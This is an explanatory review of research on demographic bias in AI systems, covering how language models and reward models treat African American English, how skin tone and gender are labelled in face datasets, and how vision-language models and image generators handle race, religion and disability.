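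For the names test, Törnberg wrote 211 short introductions, such as one about a person who enjoys quiet moments at home and likes routine. He inserted names associated with Black, White, Arab, Asian or Hispanic people, using 40 names for each group. The models then answered 39 yes-or-no questions about the person, such as whether they were hireable or intelligent, and gave about four million answers in total.

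For the dialect test, Törnberg rewrote 15 standard English introductions with AAE features such as habitual "be" and "ain't", and did the same with 20 short messages that expressed anger or frustration. The test did not use names to signal race. The models answered 14 of the earlier questions about the introductions and judged whether the messages were toxic or angry.

The table shows the average change in the share of "yes" answers for questions that both tests included, in percentage points.

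| Judgement | Black name instead of White name | AAE instead of standard English |
|---|---|---|
| Hireable | +3.1 | −30.5 |
| Self-disciplined | −6.0 | −14.8 |
| Educated speaker | −2.0 | −68.8 |
| Professional tone | −0.9 | −77.4 |

A Black name made the models slightly more likely to call a person hireable, while African American English made them much less likely to. Each effect had the same direction in all 19 models. An employer could therefore conclude that a model slightly favoured Black applicants or strongly disfavoured them, depending on whether the test used names or dialect.

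The evidence is stronger for the dialect effect than for the name effect. The fall in hireability for dialect was statistically significant in 14 models, whereas the rise for Black names was not significant in any single model. The agreement of all 19 models on names is weaker evidence than it seems, because every model was given the same names and introductions, so any peculiarity of those names would affect all the results. For instance, the Black women's names include Bessie, Hattie and Mable, which may suggest an older person as much as a Black one.

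Törnberg attributes the difference to developers correcting the biases they can easily see. Anyone can change "Emily" to "Lakisha" in a job application and notice a lower score, and discrimination by name has received much public attention. Bias against a dialect is harder to spot. Developers may therefore have used instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions, to remove the hiring penalty for minority names, and overcorrected. Two results fit this account. Arab names raised hireability even more, by 7.6 points, and the models still rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined and slightly more aggressive. But Törnberg did not compare models before and after instruction tuning, so he has not shown that it caused the difference.

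Part of the contrast may also come from the strength of the signals, since a name is one word in an introduction, while AAE changes the wording throughout. The models may also have responded to informality, not only to AAE itself. Someone who introduces themselves to an employer in casual standard English might also be rated lower for professional tone. Törnberg did not include a third version in casual standard English or another regional dialect, which would have helped separate the two effects. He argues that AAE gives no linguistic grounds for judging a speaker uneducated or unprofessional. That is a good reason to call the penalty unfair, but it does not show how much of the penalty is specific to AAE.

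Another reason the size of the effect is uncertain is that the hireability result rests on the 15 pairs of introductions, since the other 20 pairs tested only toxicity and anger. Querying 19 models repeatedly makes the estimate precise for those 15 pairs, but does not show whether it holds for what people typically write. Törnberg also applied a list of nine AAE features wherever the grammar allowed, which may have produced a heavier dialect than most people would use when introducing themselves to an employer. But *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites evidence that artificial AAE understates the effects of the real dialect. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its estimated size of 30.5 points.

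Neither test measures how a model treats Black applicants as a group. A Black applicant who writes in standard English under a typically Black name would face only the effect of the name. Törnberg did not test both signals together, so adding the two figures may not give the combined effect for an applicant who has such a name and also writes in AAE.

### Direct comparison of two texts

Models that help with hiring often compare candidates. Kondapally and colleagues tested whether this makes dialect bias worse. They used 2,019 AAE tweets with standard English translations, the same pairs Hofmann and colleagues had used, and asked three models to rate each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The models rated the tweets one at a time and then in pairs.

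The models rated AAE lower on positive traits and higher on negative ones in both settings, and the difference was larger when they were given the two versions together. This suggests that testing one text at a time can underestimate the bias in a system that ranks people. But the increase did not appear consistently in other versions of Llama, so it may depend on the model.

Telling the models which dialect each tweet was in increased the bias further. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contrary to the 2024 study by Hofmann's team, in which explicit labels led to more favourable answers. But the labels in that study named a race, while those in the newer study named a dialect. A model may have learned to avoid negative statements about Black people without learning to avoid them about "AAVE".

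The team also trained Llama 3.1 8B to give both versions of a tweet the score it had given the standard English one. This reduced the gap for several traits when the model rated tweets one at a time, but not consistently when it compared them side by side.

### AAE in training data and reward models

More than 30 million people speak AAE, but it makes up very little of the text used in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which language models learn from huge collections of text. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 public, mostly English collections. AAE made up 0.007% of documents, or about one in 14,000, in the collection with the least. Haq and Saldías report that the highest share Deas's team found in major datasets was 0.18%.

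The filters that developers use to clean these collections probably contribute to the shortage. Deas and colleagues found that most automated filters for language, toxicity and quality were more likely to keep standard English than AAE. The language-identification errors that Blodgett and colleagues found in 2016 would have this effect, as would toxicity classifiers trained on biased labels.

Bias can also enter at a later stage. Many developers use a reward model to score a language model's answers during training, and then adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring ones. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They used a set of rules to translate the prompts and answers into AAE, and checked whether the reward models still preferred the better answer.

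All 17 did so less often in AAE, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was significant for 12. In one case, the question was about a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model scored a refusal above an answer that gave the PIN when the question was in standard English, but did the reverse when the question was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

The reward models also gave lower scores to the AAE version of an answer than to the standard one. That result is less secure because it holds only for the machine translations. AAE speakers had rated text from one of the translation tools only 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so the lower scores may partly reflect awkward writing. Mire and colleagues repeated the test on 2,365 pairs written by people. Six models gave higher scores to standard English, nine to AAE, and two showed no significant difference. These pairs were mostly tweets without a prompt,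 which reward models don't normally score.

Besides comparing the human-written texts in pairs, the team calculated the correlation between each text's score on the 2016 detector and its reward. For three of the 17 models, the two methods gave significant results in opposite directions. The pairs are better evidence about dialect because they hold meaning constant, whereas the correlation also reflects differences in topic and swearing.

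When a prompt was in AAE, all 17 reward models preferred a reply in standard English to the same reply in AAE. Five of the six language models tested in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* showed a similar tendency. Given the opening "But I ain't doing no dishes", they chose to continue with "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room". Across 17,479 tweets, negative concord, as in "ain't nobody", triggered this preference most strongly. Grammar therefore seems to matter more here than it did for the hate-speech classifiers that Harris and colleagues tested.

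This preference is clearly a fault when a model edits or continues someone's writing, because it changes the writer's voice. It is less clear that a chatbot should answer in AAE. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

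## Skin tone and gender presentation in photographs

A photograph of a stranger usually comes without a name or anything the person wrote, so researchers testing whether an image system treats groups differently label what people look like. They commonly label skin tone, apparent age and gender presentation (how masculine or feminine a person looks).

### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that label a face as male or female. They grouped the faces by skin type instead of race because a test set of lighter-skinned Black people could hide a failure on darker skin.

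In two existing test collections, 80% and 86% of the people had lighter skin. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type. The researchers inferred gender from names, titles and appearance. The table shows the share of each group that the gender classification programs mislabelled.

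| Program | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

(The paper defines these error rates as one minus precision, but its results are consistent only if they are one minus recall.)

Skin type in this collection was closely correlated with country. About 86% of the African politicians had darker skin, compared with 3% of the Europeans, and the European portraits tended to be sharper. To check whether image quality explained the gap in error rates, Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison within South Africa, whose portraits were similar in quality to the European ones. The programs mislabelled 24% to 36% of darker-skinned women there and none of the lighter-skinned women. This is good evidence that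 image quality doesn't fully explain the gap, although the South African group included only about 27 lighter-skinned women.

Darker skin may still not have been the direct cause of the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that it might be correlated with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the programs' training data. In that case, skin type was itself a proxy for the features that caused the errors. The tests date from 2017, so the figures describe software that is now very old.

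### The Fitzpatrick and Monk scales

*Gender Shades* labels skin type using the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to describe how skin reacts to ultraviolet light. The scale runs from Type I skin, which burns easily and never tans, to Type VI, which never burns. It first had four types, and Types V and VI were added later to cover people of Asian, Indian and African heritage. A dermatologist can ask a patient about past sunburn, but someone labelling a photograph has to guess the type from skin colour.

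Three of the scale's six types cover white skin, two cover brown skin and only one covers black skin, according to *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* (Hazirbas, Bitton and colleagues, 2021). *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which only 42% of an ethnically diverse group fitted any of the standard definitions.

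A coarse skin-tone category can hide a high error rate among some of the people in it. Suppose a program makes errors on 5% of people with dark brown skin and 25% of people with the darkest skin. If the two groups are equally large and both count as Type VI, the measured error rate for Type VI will be 15%. Researchers often merge the six types into three pairs to make the groups more even in size, but this makes the categories coarser.

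The Harvard sociologist Ellis Monk published an alternative, the Monk scale, in 2022. It has ten colour samples from very light to very dark, and a rater picks the one closest to the person's skin. Monk chose the colours to reflect the range of skin tones across the Americas. Ten is a compromise, since raters struggle to tell neighbouring shades apart on much longer scales, such as the anthropologist Felix von Luschan's 36-shade chart.

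### How far raters agree on skin tone

Schumann and colleagues, a Google team that included Monk, tested whether people can use the new scale consistently. Their collection contains 1,515 images and 31 videos of 19 models, who together cover all ten tones. The photographer took all the pictures of each model within four hours, so that a tan could not develop or fade, but varied the pose, expression and lighting. Monk, who created the scale, chose the image that best represented each model's skin and approved the reference label, so a rating counts as correct in this study if it matches what he intended.

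The first raters were professional photographers, five in India and five in the United States. The team had considered dermatologists, but in a pilot the dermatologists tended to estimate the colour of skin hidden under clothing. The photographers rated well-lit pictures first and poorly lit ones about a week later. The median rating was within one point of Monk's label for 89% of the images among the photographers in India and 83% among those in the United States.

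Ratings from the two countries differed significantly for three of 36 images. That is weak evidence of a national difference, because 36 tests would produce about two such results by chance. Two of the three images showed the same model, whose skin Monk rated 6. Photographers in India tended to choose 3 to 5, and those in the United States 5 to 7.

A larger experiment used trained raters in India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana who had no special expertise. Five raters in each country rated each image, giving 25 ratings per image. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the people pictured. A value of 1 means the raters agree perfectly.

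| Images | Agreement between raters in the same country |
|---|---|
| All images of each model | 0.86 to 0.94 |
| Well-lit images | 0.90 to 0.96 |
| Poorly lit images | 0.82 to 0.95 |
| 86,809 faces from Open Images | 0.875 to 0.91 |

The 19 models differ greatly in skin tone, which makes high agreement easier to achieve. The last row is more convincing because Open Images is a public collection of ordinary photographs in which lighter skin is far more common.

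Raters in different countries applied the scale in measurably different ways, but their errors partly cancelled out. With all five countries combined, the median was within one point of Monk's label for 18 of the 19 photographed models. The average error was 0.78 points in both good and bad light. These labels are accurate enough to compare light skin with dark skin, but not tone 6 with tone 7.

The researchers advise using five raters, one from each of five regions, for good images, and ten for poor images or images of unknown quality. The usual number is three. They based this advice partly on the Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts the reliability of an average of k ratings from the reliability r of a single one:

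reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If r is 0.82, the lowest value in the table, three raters give a reliability of 0.93, five give 0.96 and ten give 0.98. These gains alone would hardly justify ten raters. The stronger reason for using that many is to include people from different regions. The formula treats raters' errors as independent, but raters in one country may all lean towards lighter or darker labels, and adding more raters from that country would not remove the tendency. For a system that will operate in one region, Schumann and colleagues suggest considering raters from that region.

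Good labels are expensive; the team spent about $780,000 on the non-expert ratings. According to earlier research that the study cites, the race an observer infers can affect the skin tone they perceive, so even careful rating cannot fully separate skin tone from race.

### Lighting and cameras

Measuring skin colour directly from the pixels would be much cheaper. Computer-vision researchers often use the individual typology angle (ITA):

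ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

Here L* is lightness and b* is the balance between blue and yellow. A larger angle means lighter skin. Under controlled light, the angle tracks the amount of melanin, but in ordinary photographs it also depends on the lighting. Suppose a patch of skin has an L* of 60 and a b* of 15, which gives an angle of 34°. Slightly dimmer light that lowers L* to 55 would reduce the angle for the same skin to 18°, as would yellower light that raises b* to 30.

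Schumann and colleagues tried a related method that averages the colour of the skin pixels and picks the nearest Monk sample. The software that located the skin included some of the background and missed parts of faces, particularly dark ones. Selecting a patch of skin by hand still gave inaccurate results. Human raters did better, probably because they could see the whole scene and account for the lighting.

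Cameras add an error that depends on skin tone. Default settings often expose lighter skin better, so a photograph of a dark-skinned person may lose detail that a program needs. Part of a measured performance gap between skin tones can therefore come from the camera. The harm to the person is the same whatever the source of the error, but the developer needs to know the source to decide whether to change the camera or the model.

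Tests of face recognition also suggest that image quality matters. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), a study for the US standards agency NIST, measured how often programs failed to match two photographs of the same person. In police mugshots, which follow a standard designed to give good images of people of all races, these failures were rarest for Black people. In photographs taken more hastily at border crossings, failures were generally more common for people born in Africa and the Caribbean. The two sets show different people, so the contrast cannot be attributed to image quality alone.

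### Labels from annotators and labels from the people filmed

Auditors also need to know whose opinion a label records, which differs across three widely used datasets. *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness* (Schumann, Ricco and colleagues, 2021) introduced MIAP, a relabelled part of Open Images. *FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023) labelled people in 52 occupations and activities, such as nursing and skateboarding. Hazirbas and colleagues at Facebook built Casual Conversations from videos of paid participants in five US cities.

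| Dataset | Contents | Gender | Age | Skin tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIAP | 100,000 photographs | Annotators chose predominantly feminine, predominantly masculine or unknown | Annotators chose young, middle, older or unknown | No label |
| FACET | 32,000 photographs of 50,000 people | Annotators chose more stereotypically female, more stereotypically male, outside the binary or unknown | Annotators chose under 25, 25 to 65, over 65 or unknown | Three annotators used the Monk scale |
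| Casual Conversations | 45,186 videos of 3,011 people | Participants stated it | Participants stated it | Eight annotators used the Fitzpatrick scale |

Researchers can use MIAP to test whether a person detector, such as one in a driver-assistance system, more often misses people who look feminine. The original Open Images labels were unsuitable for this because they left some people out. If the label list for a wedding photograph included "woman" but not "man", annotators drew a box around the bride but not the groom. The new annotators marked everyone, which added people to 30% of the images. The number of people labelled feminine rose by 32%, and the number labelled masculine by 21%. A test based on the old labels would not have counted an error when a detector missed one of the added people.

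Gustafson and colleagues used FACET to test how well a common person detector, Faster R-CNN, finds people with different skin tones. When they required its box to overlap the correct one by at least 75%, it found 85.0% of people with the lightest skin and 80.4% of those with the darkest. With a 50% requirement, the figures were 98.4% and 96.5%. The detector therefore found most people of every skin tone but located dark-skinned people less precisely. These results exclude the 37% of people whose skin tone annotators could not determine, many of whom may have been in poor light.

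Neither dataset can show whether a program estimates age correctly, because nobody asked the people in the pictures how old they were. If a 42-year-old looks 24, annotators and the program may both choose the youngest group, and the test will count the program's wrong answer as correct. Casual Conversations avoids this problem by using the ages participants gave. When Hazirbas and colleagues sorted those ages into three brackets, the best of three age-estimation programs reached only 54% precision. Participants in FHIBE, a later image collection, also described themselves.

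Stated labels require the participants' cooperation, so the recordings tend to be cleaner and less varied than pictures from the web. Stated labels are also unavailable for people in AI-generated images, who have no age or identity to report.

### The objection to assigning gender by appearance

A person's appearance does not reveal their gender identity. An annotator may label a trans woman masculine, and usually cannot tell that someone is non-binary. Gustafson and colleagues acknowledge that inferring gender from an image can harm the people it misgenders. MIAP has no non-binary category because its developers believe that only the people pictured can supply that label. The developers also oppose using the labels to build gender classifiers, and they set gender to "unknown" for everyone who looks young.

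Defenders of appearance labels reply that a system that reacts to appearance must be tested on appearance. A pedestrian detector, for example, has no information about anyone's identity. If it more often misses people with long hair and dresses, it puts everyone who looks that way at greater risk, however they identify. Grouping people by self-reported gender would blur this result, because each group would mix people of different appearance.

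This is a good defence for testing a detector but a poor one for testing a gender classifier. If annotators label a trans woman masculine and the program labels her male, the test counts that as correct. Appearance labels therefore hide the error the objection is about. *Gender Shades* has a similar limit, although its use of names and titles would have prevented some mistakes.

Adding a category to an appearance scale does not reliably identify non-binary people. FACET's annotators placed only 95 of 50,000 people outside the gender binary. These people looked androgynous to the annotators, and many may identify as men or women. Asking people directly works better, but it requires a sample designed for the purpose. Only 0.1% of the participants in Casual Conversations, or about three people, chose "Other" as their gender, far too few for a reliable error rate.

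### Why skin tone and race are not interchangeable

Gustafson and colleagues warn against using skin tone as a proxy for race, and a NIST study shows why the two can lead to different conclusions. In that study, Grother and colleagues tested 189 face-recognition programs on 18.27 million government photographs. Face recognition decides whether two pictures show the same person. *Gender Shades* tested gender classification, which is a different task, although many people have cited the paper as evidence about face recognition.

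The mugshots came with a race label, but the visa, immigration and border photographs came only with country of birth. Grother and colleagues used country of birth as a proxy for race and limited the analysis to 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration. The proxy would be less precise elsewhere, such as in South Africa, where a fifth of the members of parliament in *Gender Shades* had lighter skin. Even in the 24 countries, country of birth cannot show whether a person belongs to a local minority.

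Face recognition programs working with good-quality photographs most often mistook two different people for the same person when both were West African, East African or East Asian. False matches were rarest for Eastern Europeans, and the rates for some countries were 100 times those for others. False matches were slightly less common for South Asians than for East Asians, although many South Asians have darker skin, so skin tone cannot explain the whole pattern. Several programs from Chinese developers had low false-match rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the mix of faces in the training data matters.

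An audit by skin tone alone could miss most of this difference. Suppose a program falsely matches 1 in 100,000 pairs of Eastern Europeans, 100 in 100,000 pairs of East Asians and 100 in 100,000 pairs of West Africans. If the light-skinned group contains equal numbers of Eastern European and East Asian pairs, its rate will be about 50 in 100,000. The audit will show that errors are about twice as common for people with dark skin, but not that they are 100 times as common for East Asians as for Eastern Europeans.

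Race labels can hide differences too, as Buolamwini and Gebru argued about people who identify as Black. The NIST team did not analyse skin tone, partly because a program that estimated it might be less accurate for some groups, so their results do not show how much skin tone contributes within a region. The results also date from 2019, and even then a few of the programs that search a database for a face had no detectable gap in false matches.

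### Which visual cues affect vision-language models

Newer systems can respond to much more than skin tone or gender presentation. A user can show a vision-language model a photograph and ask whether the person in it seems competent or wealthy. *StylisticBias* (Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues, 2026) used a matched-pair test to find which parts of a person's appearance change the answers.

The researchers generated 500 artificial faces that varied in age, gender, ethnicity and body type. An image-editing model then made about 50 versions of each face, each with one change, such as glasses, a tattoo or different clothes. The researchers reviewed 90% of the pictures by hand and replaced the faulty ones. After dropping changes that were too subtle or implausible, they tested six open models on 15,726 images. The models chose one trait from each of 25 pairs, such as "wealthy" and "poor". Each model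 answered every question 12 times, with the wording in different orders, to reduce random variation.

For each edited picture, the measure was:

shift = share of favourable answers for the edited picture − share for the original

Among the original faces, the standard deviation of the groups' shares of favourable answers averaged 7.5 percentage points for age, 6.9 for body type, 3.8 for ethnicity and 3.0 for gender. The models tended to judge elderly and obese people less favourably. These comparisons are less reliable than those using edited faces because the groups consist of different faces. For instance, the differences by age would be larger if the image generator drew old people with sadder expressions.

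Clothing edits had the largest average effect, raising the share of favourable answers by about 4.6 points. Facial hair raised it by 4.2 points, make-up by 3.7 and glasses by 3.5, while changes of hairstyle lowered it by 2.3. About 15 of the 34 edits accounted for nearly 80% of the total effect, which is less concentrated than the paper's subtitle, "A Few Human Visual Cues Drive Most Social Biases in MLLMs", suggests.

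Kolli and colleagues acknowledge that the clothing results need careful interpretation. The original pictures show only the head and shoulders, but the clothing pictures show the whole body, so a shift can come from the clothes or from the new framing. The table gives the shifts in percentage points for some of the styles.

| Clothing | Young | Middle-aged | Elderly | Elderly minus young |
|---|---|---|---|---|
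| Smart casual | +8.2 | +12.6 | +17.3 | 9.1 |
| Professional | +8.5 | +12.6 | +16.3 | 7.8 |
| Casual | +2.1 | +5.4 | +9.7 | 7.6 |
| Sporty | +2.1 | +5.3 | +8.6 | 6.5 |
| Streetwear | −6.7 | −2.2 | +1.7 | 8.4 |

Kolli and colleagues conclude that age amplifies the effect of clothes. However, the shift in scores is 6 to 9 points larger for elderly people in every style, which would also happen if full-body pictures made age less prominent. Comparing one outfit with another avoids this problem because both pictures have the same framing. Smart casual clothes scored 14.9 points above streetwear on young people and 15.6 points above on elderly people, so clothing clearly matters, but there is little sign that it matters more with age.

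The size of the effect also depends on the question. On average, the edits raised the share of "stylish" answers by 24 points and the share of "wealthy" answers by 11, but barely changed judgements of honesty or loyalty. A model that judges style from clothes is doing what the user asked, but judging wealth that way is more worrying if, for example, a landlord uses the model to screen tenants.

All six models have at most 14 billion parameters, so the figures may not hold for the much larger models in leading commercial products. Effects were smaller in Gemma 4 than in Gemma 3, by 42% on questions about status and appearance and by up to 58% on questions about personality.

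Annotators use beards and make-up, among other cues, to decide whether someone looks masculine or feminine, and both changed the models' answers. A gap between masculine-looking and feminine-looking people in ordinary photographs may therefore partly reflect grooming and clothes. Some cues also had opposite effects for men and women. Having several piercings lowered the share of favourable answers by 2.3 points for men and raised it by 1.1 points for women, so an audit that averaged the two would find almost no effect.

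## Religion and disability in images

Religion and disability are often not visible in photographs, whereas skin tone usually is. Some people wear a headscarf or turban, or use a wheelchair, but most believers and many disabled people have no visible sign of their religion or disability. The trade publication RetailWire reports research by the Business Disability Forum suggesting that fewer than one in ten disabled people use a wheelchair, although advertisers rely heavily on pictures of people who do. An analyst who labels people from pictures will identify only the group members with visible signs and count everyone else as outside the group.

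### When an audit finds only the marked members

Suppose employers use a program to score recorded video interviews, and an auditor has the recordings but no other information about the candidates. The auditor makes two comparisons, each with 10,000 candidates, 1,000 of whom belong to the group being studied.

The first comparison concerns Muslim women, 300 of whom wear a headscarf. The program reads faces less accurately when cloth covers the hair, so it passes 40% of the women in headscarves and 60% of all the others, Muslim or not. The second comparison concerns disabled candidates, 100 of whom have a wheelchair visible in their recordings. The other 900 have conditions such as autism or chronic pain, which can affect eye contact and facial expression, and the program marks candidates down for differences in either.

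| Group | Marked members who pass | Unmarked members who pass | Everyone else who passes | True gap (points) | Gap the auditor measures (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muslim women | 40% of 300 | 60% of 700 | 60% of 9,000 | 6.0 | 20.0 |
| Disabled candidates | 58% of 100 | 40% of 900 | 60% of 9,000 | 18.2 | 0.2 |

The auditor more than triples the gap for Muslim women and misses almost the whole gap for disabled candidates. Yet precision for the marked group is perfect in both cases, because everyone the auditor labels as a member is one. (Real markers are less precise. Some Christian women cover their hair, and a person with a broken leg may use a wheelchair for a month.)

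Recall is only 30% and 10%, but low recall alone would cause little error here. If the marked members were typical of their groups, the auditor would measure gaps of 5.6 and 16.5 points, less than a tenth below the true ones. The errors are large because the marked members are not typical. The program reacts to the headscarf itself, so women who wear one fare worse than other Muslim women. It also reacts to eye contact and expression, which have little to do with using a wheelchair. The 20-point figure is still a sound result about headscarves, and is wrong only if the auditor reports it as the gap for Muslims.

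Hidden characteristics can matter for a system that receives only pictures. A condition can leave traces in a picture that affect a program's score, even though no observer could reliably label the condition from them. An auditor would need to know who has the condition to discover that the program penalises them.

### Melange and the limits of visual cues

Researchers who test vision-language models for bias must decide which groups a picture can show. Rezaei, Asgary and Jalili Sabet (2026), in *Melange*, explain their choices in unusual detail. They started from BBQ, a collection of text questions about pairs of people. In one question, a Christian and a Jewish person are due to speak to new students, and the model must say which one argues against scientific ideas. The text does not contain the answer, so the correct response is "unknown".

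The researchers turned such questions into pictures and dropped the questions for which they saw no reliable visual cue. They removed sexual orientation and nationality entirely. They also left out comparisons between people with and without a mental illness from the disability category, and comparisons between transgender and cisgender people from the gender category. Seven categories remained: age, gender, appearance, socioeconomic status, race, religion and disability.

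The researchers used an image generator to make each person and each background separately, then combined them into scenes. They matched the two people on apparent age, gender and race, except where one of these was the characteristic being tested. The benchmark has 12,640 scenarios with ten images each, for a total of 126,400 images.

They then tested 23 open models in two main ways. In the text version, the model read a description of both people. In the image version, it received the picture and could answer "left", "right" or "unknown". The fairness score is the share of answers that were "unknown".

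| Model | Text | Image | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.950 | 0.852 | −0.098 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 0.912 | 0.806 | −0.106 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.956 | 0.542 | −0.414 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 0.909 | 0.384 | −0.525 |
| Average change for all 23 models | | | −0.291 |

Every model scored lower with images. The size of the drop depended more on model family than on parameter count. Models with good text scores usually had better image scores too, but InternVL3.5-38B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B were clear exceptions. Adding a neutral scene description recovered only 0.047 on average.

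When a model chose a person, the choice fitted the stereotype in about 85% of cases with text and 73% with images. Combining these averages gives a rough estimate that stereotyped answers doubled, from 18% of all answers with text to 36% with images, because models chose a person far more often when they had a picture.

Part of the drop may come from inflated text scores. BBQ has been public since 2022, so some models may have learned its questions in training, whereas the pictures are new. The benchmark also contains no questions with a definite answer, so a model that always replied "unknown" would score a perfect 1, even if it was useless or discriminated in other tasks.

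### How models "recognised" religion

A model might also choose "unknown" because it cannot make out the people in the picture. To check this, Rezaei and colleagues asked seven of the models which of the two people had the characteristic in question, such as looking wealthier. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Characteristic | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Gender | 99.7% |
| Age | 98.7% |
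| Race | 93.8% |
| Disability | 90.7% |
| Appearance | 89.4% |
| Socioeconomic status | 86.2% |
| Religion | 84.8% |

The researchers acknowledge that a picture cannot in principle reveal someone's faith. They attribute the result for religion to visible markers, such as religious clothing or headwear, that the image generator had added. An answer counted as correct if it matched the religion named in the original scenario, so the models were recovering that label from markers the generator had drawn.

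If the models always answered correctly when a pair contained a usable marker and guessed otherwise, an accuracy of 85% implies that about 70% of the pairs contained one (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.85). Far fewer pairs of people in a real crowd would contain one. The religion results therefore apply to people who look the way image generators depict Jews, Muslims and Christians.

The researchers kept socioeconomic status in the benchmark but left it out of their analysis of stereotypes, because appearance does not reliably indicate a person's group. They also did not control for facial expression or the colour of clothes, which could affect the answers if the generator drew one group with sadder faces.

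An earlier benchmark, *VLBiasBench* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2024), excluded less, with nationality, religion and disability all among its nine single categories. Wang, Cao and colleagues generated 46,848 images, partly by adding the name of a group to an otherwise neutral prompt. A generator can follow such a prompt only by inventing a national or religious look. This is a reasonable way to test responses to stereotyped appearances, but it provides no evidence about most members of those groups, who do not look like the pictures.

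### What image generators draw for "disabled"

Researchers have studied the generators' output in more detail for disability. *They only care to show us the wheelchair* (Mack, 2024) reports on eight focus groups in which 25 disabled people discussed generated images. The models repeatedly drew the same reductive type for each disability. Participants worried that the images would spread stereotypes they already knew from society, and they disliked having to reword prompts repeatedly to get varied results. They suggested that a tool should return several quite different images for each prompt and display the prompt alongside them.

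The stereotypes they identified included sad or lonely people in wheelchairs, superheroes with bionic limbs, and scenes from horror films. The models also drew equipment badly, and one picture showed a white cane held under the armpit. In *Toward Community-Led Evaluations of Text-to-Image AI Representations*, Bennett, Kane and Harrington (2025) asked 21 people with varied disabilities and health conditions to write and edit their own prompts, and found that this largely failed to improve the results.

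Focus groups can show what is wrong with a picture but not how often such problems occur. In *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds*, Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff (2026) measured their frequency with the benchmark INCLUDE-BENCH. They wrote 352 prompts, such as "Photo of a disabled Person at a museum", and used each of 17 models to generate 20 images per prompt, 119,680 in total. The prompts described a person as disabled, impaired, mobility impaired, blind, deaf, deafblind or mute, or mentioned no disability. Some added an age, gender, race, place or activity.

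The researchers cropped each picture to the main person and used a program to sort the cropped pictures into ten clusters of similar images. Wheelchairs were typical of two clusters. The published shares imply that these two held about 80% of the pictures of "mobility impaired" people and, more surprisingly, about 73% of those of "disabled" people. Blind people often appeared in blindfolds, which blind people do not normally wear.

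The people in the pictures were also much older. The table shows how often certain groups appeared, as a multiple of how often they appeared when the prompt mentioned no disability. A vision-language model assigned the age, gender and race labels.

| People in the picture | "Disabled" | "Mobility impaired" | "Blind" | "Deaf" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older White women | 11.4 | 19.6 | 5.5 | 3.2 |
| Older White men | 7.5 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 2.9 |
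| Young White women | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Disability becomes more common with age, so some difference is realistic. The ratios also depend on how rarely the models draw older people in general. Neither factor is likely to explain an elevenfold increase.

Automatic quality scores may reinforce the wheelchair stereotype. The researchers used CLIP, a model that matches images to text, to score how well each picture matched a description of a disabled person. The wheelchair clusters were the least varied and scored highest, at 0.24 and 0.22, while most of the others scored between 0.16 and 0.20. A developer who selected pictures by this score would therefore favour those showing wheelchairs.

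Lichtenberg and colleagues left cognitive and intellectual disabilities out of INCLUDE-BENCH because these are less visible. Yet by the figures they cite, cognitive impairments are the most common kind among US adults, at 13.8%, compared with 12.2% for mobility impairments. The benchmark also relied entirely on automatic measures, and no disabled people judged the images.

### How generators depict conditions with no visible sign

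In *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models*, Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested the wheelchair default more directly and then turned to mental illness. They used two models from 2023, Stable Diffusion XL and DALL·E 3. For the first experiment, they had each model generate 100 images of "a person with a disability" and 100 each of people with a mobility impairment, blind people and deaf people. They left out conditions without clear visual cues, such as chronic illness. They then used CLIP to measure how similar the general images were to each specific set, on a scale where 1 means identical.

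| Pictures compared with "a person with a disability" | Stable Diffusion XL | DALL·E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mobility impairment | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Deaf | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Blind | 0.81 | 0.80 |

Both models defaulted to mobility impairment when depicting disability, and the difference was larger for Stable Diffusion XL. Similar lighting or backgrounds also raise these scores, so they can rank the three conditions but do not show how many pictures contained a wheelchair. The INCLUDE-BENCH clusters are better evidence of how often wheelchairs appear, and they cover newer models.

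The second experiment used prompts for depression, bipolar disorder and anxiety disorders. The models had no device to draw for these conditions, so they conveyed them through mood. An automatic analysis rated the overall mood as negative in 99% of Stable Diffusion XL's pictures of mental disorders, compared with 34% of its pictures of physical and sensory disabilities. For DALL·E 3, the figures were 88% and 63%. Three human judges compared pairs of Stable Diffusion XL pictures and chose the mental-disorder picture as more negative in 46 of 48 judgements.

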